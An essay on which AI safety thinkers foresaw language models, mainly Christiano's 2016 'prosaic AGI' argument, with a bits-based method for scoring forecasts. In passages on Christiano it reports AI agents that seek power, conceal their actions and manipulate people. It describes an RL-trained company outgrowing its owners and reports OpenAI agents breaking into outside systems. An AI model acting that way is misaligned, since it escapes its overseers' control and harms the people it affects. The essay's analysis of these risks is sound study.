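# Which AI safety thinkers foresaw language models? The competing claims and how to judge them

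## The turn to language models and the people said to have foreseen it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Since about 2020 the leading AI companies have pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks people can do, mainly by enlarging such networks and then adjusting them with human feedback and reinforcement learning. This approach, the language-model paradigm, led to ChatGPT.

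AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm, predates the turn to language models. In 2008, when no program could write a coherent page, people in the field were already debating how quickly a machine might outgrow human control. Once language models worked, people began to argue about which of the field's thinkers had foreseen them. Those named most often are Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever.

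Verdicts on them differ widely. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI during much of this period, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that events have "vindicated" Christiano on two large questions about how AI would develop. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, takes nearly the opposite view of the wider community of people who warn of AI catastrophe. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock, who finds that community's forecasts wrong "nearly without exception" and singles out Yudkowsky. However, Ngo is judging predictions about the technology, while Mock mostly complains that the forecasters misjudged politicians.

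### How a language model works

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody writes the rules by hand. Training networks with many layers is called deep learning.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its error on that token, called the loss, is $-\log p$. After the words "The capital of France is", a network that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that gives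 it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. An algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This is repeated for billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, a run now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

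The network learns skills such as translation, arithmetic and programming to the extent that they help with prediction, even though the procedure doesn't specify them. For example, it can guess the last line of a calculation more easily if it can do the calculation. For years it was unclear how far this would go, and leading people in the field got it wrong. Ngo quotes the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's account of the disagreement inside DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, thought language had limited value for AI because it lacked "grounding", meaning contact with the physical world. Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI, replied that the people who wrote the text were grounded, so the text already contained their knowledge of the world.

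Scaling means improving a model mainly by adding computing power, data and parameters. Its effect on language models is unusually predictable, because the loss falls along a smooth curve as all three grow together. The new abilities that a given drop in the loss will bring are harder to predict.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions, as a page of homework would. To make it helpful, developers add reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The effect can be large. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter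 version of InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

The most recent stage also uses RL, but on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also connect them to browsers, memory and other software, which turns them into agents that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most earlier progress to larger pretraining runs, but it attributes a growing share of progress since January 2025 to this later training and to extra computing when models are run.

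So the finished product combines two traditions, learning from text and learning from reward. A forecaster in 2015 could have expected either one to succeed without expecting anyone to combine them.

### From 2012 to 2026

Deep learning's breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned without any text, first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its win suggested to many people that reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds was the way to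 general AI.

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. OpenAI released GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, in June 2018. Ngo describes it as mainly the project of Alec Radford and Sutskever. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, led the push to scale up. Ngo reports that Amodei defended it partly on safety grounds, arguing that research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals people intend, would need models capable enough to hold a conversation. GPT-3 could often do a task it had never trained for after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and this ability first persuaded many outsiders.

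DeepMind, the most prominent AI laboratory of the time, was slow to react to language models. By Ngo's account, it paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2, and it began its first large language model, Gopher, only in 2020, after Irving arrived. This bears on any claim of foresight, because if the route had been obvious in 2018, DeepMind had the most to gain from seeing it and would have started then.

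OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher close to the work described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT was an earlier OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the internet. The public adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier product, and many billions of dollars of investment followed. In 2025 reasoning models reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) recounts that by the autumn of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's new code (80% of it in May).

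How hard the prediction was depends on when it was made relative to these dates. Someone who praised language models in the summer of 2020 could already look at GPT-3, while someone writing in 2016 had AlphaGo but no GPT model.

### The four people

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026. He also founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The claim that he foresaw language models rests partly on his 2016 essay about "prosaic AGI", his term for AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. It also rests on his later argument for a slow takeoff, meaning a slow transition from roughly human-level AI to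 far stronger AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI long before the large companies did. MIRI's biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, presents him as a founding researcher of AI alignment with more than twenty years of influential work. Admirers credit him with seeing the danger first. But he expected a much faster takeoff than the one so far, which counts against him, and critics argued in 2022 that his record was a reason to defer to him less.

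Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. He is also a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported its launch in September. Legg's supporters cite the date he forecast for AGI. Hassabis recalls that in 2010 Legg predicted AGI in about 20 years, and judges the forecast "pretty much on track", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The case for Legg is weaker on method, since Ngo writes that around 2018 the AGI team Legg had founded was training virtual characters in simulated worlds.

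Ilya Sutskever, one of the three makers of AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* (2024) that he left in May 2024 and a month later announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only stated goal is to safely build AI smarter than humans. The case that Sutskever foresaw language models rests much more on what he built, above all GPT-1, than on any published forecast. Sceptics can answer that an engineer's successful bet is not the same as a prediction.

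### Who counts as a safety thinker

Legg and Sutskever worry about AI risk but have also founded AI companies, and it is disputed whether they count as safety thinkers. Legg has the better claim. Ngo places him among the early participants in LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field grew up, and recalls that he gave talks warning about AGI before founding DeepMind, where he later set up a technical safety team. But Ngo calls him a central example of "self-sabotaging" safety strategy, because he had founded the secretive AGI team with the simulated worlds as well as the safety team. Sutskever made his clearest public commitment to safety when he founded his present company, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. That company is also a competitor in the AI race, and Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), gives its total reported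 funding as $8 billion.

A rule that excluded everyone who had helped to build the technology would exclude more than these two. Ngo's main argument is that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work that made language models useful, and Christiano's work on human feedback is one of the main examples. Christiano disagrees about how much it mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good dialogue, and Ngo brings up the InstructGPT comparison in reply. Even MIRI, as Ngo understands it, once justified trying to build AGI itself. It seems more useful to keep all four names and ask what each person expected, and when, than to start by excluding people who helped to build the technology.

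### Why the credit matters

Most people cannot inspect an unreleased AI model or check an argument about how one will behave. They have to decide whom to trust, and one of the few things they can look at is a person's track record, meaning all of that person's past predictions, right or wrong.

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, and came away worried that speculation about AI was distracting it from the global poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he calls that view a plain mistake and says he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI back then "much, much more". He works for the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, so a change of mind like his can affect where money goes. But he extends the credit to a whole community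 and admits that this is a blunt rule for a group with vast disagreements, so he can't use it to decide whom to believe when Christiano and Yudkowsky differ.

Anyone who gives Christiano or Legg extra weight for having been right before is in effect choosing between policies, because their current warnings are specific and some call for costly action. In September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three, but said the figures did not come from any precise model (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). By mid-November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also told Dwarkesh Patel that he wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can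 keep their models and research secrets from being stolen (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Legg's public position is milder. He finds a proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models, without pausing it, "worth considering", and stands by a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026).

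Correct predictions can also lend credibility to ideas they don't support. Ngo thinks this happened at OpenAI. Christiano's predictions about AI came true, and people took this as evidence for the company's research directions and overall strategy, which others there were defending for quite different reasons. Ngo would prefer that people decide whom to fund and work for partly by who is willing to talk honestly about what went wrong. Marcus worries that people believe forecasters even when their records are poor. He argues that these forecasters' talk of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and helped convince the US government that it had to have the technology.

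People also use old predictions against their opponents. The psychologist Steven Pinker set out his reasons for doubting that AI is very dangerous, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). After answering those reasons, Alexander accused Pinker of having thought further progress implausible at each new GPT since 2019.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. That is probably right for a reader who can weigh the current evidence directly. Everyone else is already relying on somebody's judgement, and so has some reason to ask how accurate that person's past predictions were.

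## What counts as having foreseen a technology

Someone who is said to have "foreseen language models" may have believed any of six different things:

1. AI would learn its abilities, and programmers would not write them in by hand.
2. Scaling would drive progress.
3. Predicting text would be the route to general AI.
4. One model would do many kinds of task, with no separate system for each.
5. All this would happen at roughly a certain time.
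6. The safety problems would take a certain form.

The first four are route forecasts, meaning claims about which technical method will work. The fifth is a timing forecast. People have held some of these beliefs while rejecting others.

The claim about learning stopped being distinctive soon after AlexNet, so a thinker who made it in 2016 gets little credit. Scaling stayed contentious much longer. In May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. A large majority rejected the statement that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, though a person could reject such a strong statement and still think scale mattered a great deal. A narrow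 majority regarded recent large models as significant steps towards AGI.

Someone can believe in scaling without believing that text is the right thing to train on. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, lays out the case for text by following a model's loss as it falls, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5, and at around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense. People achieve roughly 0.7. As a model approaches that level, its remaining errors are rare and each adds very little to the loss, such as when a dead character is alive ten sentences later or ice cream melts in a freezer. To remove them, a model would have to understand what the text is about. Branwen found this argument logically impeccable but unconvincing, because nobody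 could show in advance that a real network would get that far with the available computing power and text, and it might have needed more text than exists.

Predicting generality is also different from predicting learning and scale. Branwen attributes to DeepMind a "weak scaling hypothesis", under which researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain, enlarge each one, and then join them together. A person with that view would have expected learning and scale but not GPT-3.

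Branwen gives much of the credit on timing to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain sometime in the 2020s. Moravec was extrapolating the price of computing, so his forecast would be the same whether machines learned from text, games or robot bodies.

The LessWrong post *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?* says that people in the field usually discussed an AI's goals, its utility function (a numerical measure of its preferences), and its capacity to deceive. The poster saw none of these in GPT-3. However, these terms better fit the agents that came after it. Whether the field foresaw the safety problems of language models therefore depends on which generation of models is meant.

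Requiring all six claims would be unreasonable. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave the first claim a 50% chance, and each later claim a 50% chance if the earlier ones were true. That would have been quite a bold position for 2015, yet it implies a probability of only $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%, that all six are true.

### What a statement commits its author to

People can call a technology possible without forecasting it. Respondents to the 2022 survey split almost evenly on whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Those who agreed could consistently think that nobody would ever build such a model.

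A stated probability is much more useful, because others can score it. A conditional analysis falls in between. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone sees only a 10% chance that AGI will come from existing methods, but is 90% sure that if it does, its developers will train it with human feedback. That person puts the chance of both at 9%. If both happen, the person deserves credit for linking them, but not for expecting AGI to come from existing methods.

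Research priorities are harder to interpret. A sensible researcher considers both how likely a scenario is and how much good their work would do if that scenario happened. If work on scenario A would be ten times as useful as work on scenario B, A is the better choice as long as it is more than a tenth as likely as B. So a researcher's choice of topic shows that they took a scenario seriously, but not necessarily that they expected it.

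We can infer a minimum probability from a bet at stated odds. A person who risks $1 to win $9, and cares only about the money, must think the chance of winning is above 10%. But when people say a company is "betting" on a technology, they rarely know the odds. Branwen describes OpenAI's commitment to scaling as a startup-like bet, and adds that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to regret if scaling failed. On that account, the bet made sense even with a modest chance of success.

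Building a technology takes more resources than any other way of expressing a belief in it. Builders are also usually the best informed, because they see experimental results before anyone else does. But building is the hardest expression of belief to treat as a prediction, because a builder who succeeds has partly caused the outcome. The belief that building requires can also be narrow. OpenAI's researchers had to think GPT-1 was worth training, but they didn't have to think its successors would become the main route to AGI.

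### Foresight and early recognition

Two essays often come up in arguments about who saw language models coming. The first is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a month after GPT-2 came out. Sutton argues from the history of AI that researchers like to build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods able to use ever cheaper computing then overtake those systems. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed twenty years later, and Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can scale without limit.

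This is a clear statement about scaling and learning, and it had opponents at the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). But Sutton's essay gives no dates or probabilities and doesn't propose text prediction as the route, and he has never claimed that it does. Crediting him with foreseeing the language-model paradigm would attribute to him a view he rejects. When Patel asked him about the field's biggest surprises, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he began with language models, saying that their success "wasn't expected" because "language seemed different". He isn't sure that they are an example of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous computing power but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. By 2026 he was putting language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence,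 according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Branwen's essay has the opposite problem, because it is about exactly the right technology but he wrote it after GPT-3 came out. He says GPT-3 surprised him, since he had suspected from other large models that the gains from scale were starting to tail off. He had been sceptical when others argued for scaling, and he writes that "I was wrong and they were right". He also knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

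Patel has introduced Branwen as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen describes changing his mind slowly. In the mid-2000s he read Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and thought the idea that enough computing power would produce the right algorithms was magical thinking. He started paying attention after AlexNet. GPT-2 shook him, and he treated GPT-3 as the crucial test, because if the sceptics were right, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 should have been unimpressive. This is early recognition, which means understanding the significance of a development once its first results are available.

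Early recognition still deserves credit, because many capable people saw the same results and drew a different conclusion. Branwen remembers people on Twitter taking GPT-3 as proof that scaling worked badly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that his earlier scepticism was mistaken, and that he "updated, hard" sometime during the pandemic after seeing the empirical case. He later took a position at OpenAI.

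The line between foresight and recognition is partly a matter of choice. The LessWrong post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* argues that something like ChatGPT's breakthrough became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That seems about right for the claim about text. Statements made before GPT-2 was announced in February 2019 then count as foresight, and those made after GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 count as recognition. Statements from the fifteen months in between have to be argued case by case.

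Recognising a technology early doesn't make someone good at predicting what people will do with it. In the 2020 essay, Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. In 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he expected the largest companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their strongest models directly. ChatGPT came out that November, and he later marked this as his most important wrong prediction. The same list of predictions includes "Perhaps math?", followed by reasons to think that automated theorem proving was about to improve abruptly. He was right about this, but it is hard to say how right because he hedged the prediction with "perhaps".

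### A measure of credit

Suppose forecaster A gave probability $p_A$ to what in fact happened, and forecaster B gave it $p_B$. The likelihood ratio is $p_A/p_B$, and A's credit relative to B is its logarithm:

$$\text{credit} = \log_2 \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The justification is Bayes' theorem. A reader who trusted A and B equally before the event should afterwards multiply the odds in A's favour by the likelihood ratio. Over several independent predictions the ratios multiply, so their logarithms can be added to keep a running total. Each bit of credit doubles the odds.

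In an invented example, a forecaster in 2015 gives a 10% chance that text prediction will be the main route to general AI, and the rest of the field gives it 2%. If it happens, the forecaster scores $\log_2(0.10/0.02)$, or about 2.3 bits, more than the field, even though both thought the event unlikely. If it doesn't happen, the field scores $\log_2(0.98/0.90)$, or about 0.12 bits, more than the forecaster. It is therefore unfair to dismiss a real thinker for never having said that language models would probably succeed.

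Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and says so can expect to gain about 0.12 bits over the field. If the same forecaster announces 50% to look prophetic, the expected result is a loss of about 0.4 bits.

Christiano applied the same measure to a disagreement with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%, so a success would count one bit in Yudkowsky's favour, and a failure would count about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's. One commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight over a single question, which neither man had studied closely, was far too much. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that a bigger portfolio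 of bets would have been better. The formula measures the evidence from one question, but not how far that evidence applies to a person's judgement on other questions.

In most such calculations, the least reliable number is the probability attributed to the field. If the field in the invented example had really been at 5%, the forecaster's credit would fall from 2.3 bits to 1. Surveys are of limited help, because the share of people who agree with a statement is not the probability that any of them gives it. Recollections years later of what "everyone thought" are worse evidence and deserve little weight, because researchers can misjudge their field's views even at the time. In 2022, Michael and colleagues also asked their respondents to guess what the others would answer, and the respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling.

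### Four hard cases

Suppose a person lists twenty scenarios and one comes true. The list can be scored only if it gives probabilities, and then the misses count as well as the hit. Say the scenarios are independent, and the person gave each a 10% chance where the field gave each 2%. On a logarithmic score, the hit alone would put the person 2.32 bits ahead of the field, but each of the nineteen misses loses 0.12 bits, or 2.33 in total, so the person ends up about level with the field. This is the right result, because the person expected two of the scenarios to happen, the field expected fewer than one, and one did.

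A forecaster can also be right for the wrong reason. A linguist in 2015 might have expected language to be the route to AGI because she thought grammar was the key to thought, and therefore expected engineers to build grammar into their machines. That view isn't far-fetched, since even in 2022 about half of the NLP researchers surveyed thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. Judging each part of the forecast separately helps, because the linguist is right that language mattered and wrong about how the machines would acquire it. But the likelihood ratio can't distinguish a lucky guess from an insight, because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome. Telling them apart requires checking what else the reasoning implied. For someone deciding whom to believe about the next ten years, those other implications matter more than the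 correct prediction, because the same reasoning will produce the next forecast.

Neural networks are an example of the right method being championed decades too early. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes the perceptron, a simple learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. The *New York Times* called it the embryo of a computer that would one day "walk, talk, see, write". By 1971 the field had largely turned to hand-written rules, yet every large language model today descends from Rosenblatt's approach. A prediction for "one day" is impossible to refute and useless for planning. If an admirer in 1960 had given neural networks a 90% chance of being the route, and the field had given them 10%, the admirer's forecast would now score 3.2 bits better than the field's. But if the same admirer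 had ruled out any date after 1980, the timing forecast would score minus infinity, the logarithm of the zero probability it gave to what happened. It seems best to report the two scores separately, because an average would hide both what the admirer got right and what they got wrong.

Finally, some predictions stayed private, such as Dario Amodei's unpublished document on scaling. A private document can be good evidence of what its author believed if its date and full text can be verified. But people tend to release such documents when the predictions have turned out well. If fifty researchers privately write down fifty different routes to AGI and only the one who was right publishes, outsiders see a bold, correct prediction and never learn of the other forty-nine. The author of a private prediction may deserve credit for excellent judgement, but not for informing other people, who could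 not have acted on a prediction they hadn't seen.

### Questions to ask about each thinker

- Which of the six claims did the person make, and are the original words definite enough to have been wrong?
- When did they make it, and which results were already public?
- Did they call the outcome possible, give it a probability, analyse what would follow from it, work on it, bet on it or build it? What is the lowest probability that would make sense of what they said or did?
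- What did other informed people believe at the same date?
- What else did the person predict around then, and how much of it failed?
- What reason did they give, and what else should have happened if the reason was sound?
- Could anyone outside their own circle have read the prediction before it came true?

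## Christiano's "prosaic AGI": a research priority read as a prediction

The claim that Paul Christiano foresaw language models begins with a short essay he published on 19 November 2016, a year and a half before GPT-1. In it, he argued that alignment researchers should prepare first for "prosaic" AGI, which he defined as AGI that can replicate human behaviour but "doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. He also described it as AGI whose development turns up no "unknown unknowns".

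"Prosaic" describes how the AGI is built, and the machine could still be far more capable than any person. Some alignment researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that safe AGI would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone had, and that the world would be in serious trouble if AGI arrived before that understanding. Christiano asked what researchers could do in that case, if engineers reached AGI with existing learning algorithms, more computing power and a lot of trial and error.

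His example of the danger is an organisation that consists entirely of software, whose owners use reinforcement learning (RL) to make it maximise profit. It might beat human companies at producing cheap widgets, influencing governments and manipulating people. Its shareholders would do well while they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but as AI improved it would become much more powerful than its owners or the police. An RL system can learn to pursue profit because profit is easy to calculate, but nobody knew how to make one pursue what the shareholders actually wanted. Careful developers could limit their systems, but anyone who cheated would gain an economic advantage, and a few cheats might overtake everyone else.

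Christiano thought there was "a reasonable chance (>10%)" that people would build prosaic AGI. He also guessed that, if prosaic AGI is possible, there was a significant but unquantified chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years (by some date between November 2026 and November 2036).

### An argument that works at 10%

The case for working on prosaic AGI first rests on four claims:

- Prosaic AGI is possible. Christiano knew of no convincing argument against it, and thirty years of AI research had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power do surprisingly well against methods that depend on understanding how to think.
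- It would be dangerous. Researchers had several ideas for alignment but none that anyone could turn into working code, and he didn't expect the process of building prosaic AGI to supply one.
- Researchers could start at once. Most of what they would learn later, such as the exact design of the network, made little difference to the alignment proposals of the time.
- The work would be useful even if AGI turned out to need new ideas, because it would probably still use many of the same techniques.

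Christiano argued that researchers could start at once, and he put a limit on how much they lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on which network design is eventually used, and the likeliest design has probability $p$. A researcher who assumes that design will be right with probability $p$, so knowing the answer in advance could make the work at most $1/p$ times as productive. With four equally likely designs, the limit is a factor of four.

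MIRI objected that aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible. Christiano replied that such claims are very hard to establish, because doing so requires ruling out every possible solution. He also argued that if the problem is infeasible, that would be vital to know, since the world would then have to rely on people agreeing not to build prosaic AGI.

Christiano's argument does not require prosaic AGI to be likely. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, and he thought early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic. In the extreme case where prosaic AGI always comes early, every other kind comes late, and work on one kind is useless for the other, work on prosaic AGI is the better choice if its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If half the value of that work carries over to other kinds of AGI, the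 threshold falls to just under 5%. So a researcher who was 90% sure that AGI would need a new theory of intelligence could have accepted the argument and worked only on prosaic AGI.

Read as a forecast, the essay commits Christiano only to a probability above 10%. A forecast of 10% would score 1 bit better than a field that gave prosaic AGI 5%. But Christiano thought that someone in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of possibilities. Against that baseline, a 10% forecast would score between 0 and −1 bit. He published only a lower limit and may well have believed a higher figure. A forecast of 40%, for example, would score 2 bits better than a field at 10%.

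Other people were also starting from machine learning that year. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo names *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Dario Amodei as lead author, as an early step in the same direction. Even at MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) explored eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and cited Christiano's writing from the year before. The researchers we would compare Christiano with may therefore have been partly following him, which makes the baseline even harder to set.

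### Reinforcement learning and the missing text

Christiano expected developers to train superhuman prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, since he thought pushing other methods past human performance would need new ideas. This reasoning is sensible because a system that learns by imitating people has no obvious way to surpass them, while one that learns from reward can keep improving as long as better performance earns more reward. He found it easy to imagine such a system playing games with superhuman flexibility, which was a natural thing to imagine in the year of AlphaGo.

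Christiano did not single out text prediction as a training method. He brought up natural language as one of two appealing approaches to alignment, in which a machine would understand and carry out instructions in ordinary words. He said that nobody had any idea how to write the code.

For several years Christiano's emphasis on RL looked like a clear mistake, because GPT-3 was trained without it. From 2024, RL returned with the reasoning models. A defender of Christiano can point out that his sentence was about superhuman AGI, and that RL has driven much of the progress beyond human level. This defence is right, within limits, and it supports his reasoning as well as his conclusion.

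But RL works on these models because pretraining has already taught them language, mathematics and code. DeepMind made a serious attempt to train agents by reward without text. Ngo recalls that its AGI team spent a while around 2018 developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating each other, as animals had. He doesn't think anything came of it. Someone reading Christiano's essay in 2016 would have found no reason in it to fund GPT-1 over Gaia. The return of RL shows that Christiano was right about a late stage of training, but his essay left out pretraining.

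The essay has held up best in predicting what form the safety problem would take. Christiano warned that RL would optimise a concrete, easily calculated signal instead of what people want, and today's reasoning models train on such signals. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports Christiano's current version of the warning, that RL could give AI agents an incentive to seek power and conceal what they are doing. Christiano thinks recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems show that the risk is no longer just theoretical.

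Christiano's view of what researchers would learn along the way has aged less well. He thought having prosaic AGI in front of them might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do. Yet machines that follow instructions in ordinary language, which nobody could program in 2016, are now a consumer product, in large part because of pretraining.

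Christiano could fairly answer that the hard part remains. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he said that human feedback "will probably break down at some point" and put his own research centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He was more optimistic in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI believed.

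### What would have counted as a new idea?

Ngo thinks the prosaic intuition has proved right, because AGI is much closer and "we haven't learned any fundamentally new things about intelligence in the process". Whether he is right depends on what counts as fundamentally new. Christiano offered no test for this, but he listed the kinds of detail that alignment researchers could manage without: network architectures, optimisation strategies, tricks for reducing variance and auxiliary objectives.

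The transformer is an architecture, so it is on the list, and translation networks used attention, its central mechanism, before 2016. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines parts that were already familiar. Reasoning training applies ordinary reinforcement learning to a model that can already get some of the answers right.

Pretraining is harder to classify. Language models were an old idea in 2016, but the range of skills that a big enough one learned surprised specialists. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt was arguably an unknown unknown. But OpenAI didn't need to understand this ability to produce it, so pretraining fits the part of Christiano's definition about new ideas better than the part about surprises.

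One possible test of the prosaic claim is whether a good machine-learning researcher from November 2016 could read a few pages on how today's models work and recognise all the parts. The models' size and results would probably astonish the researcher, but little else would. The claim would have failed this test if progress had stalled until someone found a new learning rule by studying the brain, or worked out a mathematical theory of agency of the kind MIRI was looking for.

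However, the test is lenient, because most inventions look like combinations of familiar things once they exist. An engineer of 1895, for example, would have recognised nearly every part of the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The fewer ideas Christiano's admirers count as "qualitatively new", the more probable prosaic AGI was to begin with, and the less credit anyone deserves for expecting it.

Some researchers think the verdict is premature. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a very different approach he calls brain-like AGI, and estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagree with him. Thane Ruthenis, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, finds it extraordinary to assume that the field has already stumbled on a complete theory of cognition. Their position has become harder to defend as language models have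 taken on original mathematics and long, independent projects. If Byrnes and Ruthenis are right, prosaic AGI will have been the wrong route, but Christiano's ">10%" will still have been a reasonable estimate.

### Takeoff and dates

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is a separate claim, and it could be true whatever method produces AGI. He published it in 2018 and defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates output takes more than twenty years to double, so by his definition the question is still open.

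Christiano explained his reasoning in December 2021 on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk. He said the cost of running a given AI task halves roughly every year. This makes little difference while AI does little of the world's work, since running twice as many networks in self-driving cars hardly changes total output. Once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, halving their cost is more like doubling the workforce. He thought bottlenecks would reduce the gain, but not by enough to stretch the process over decades. His best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month.

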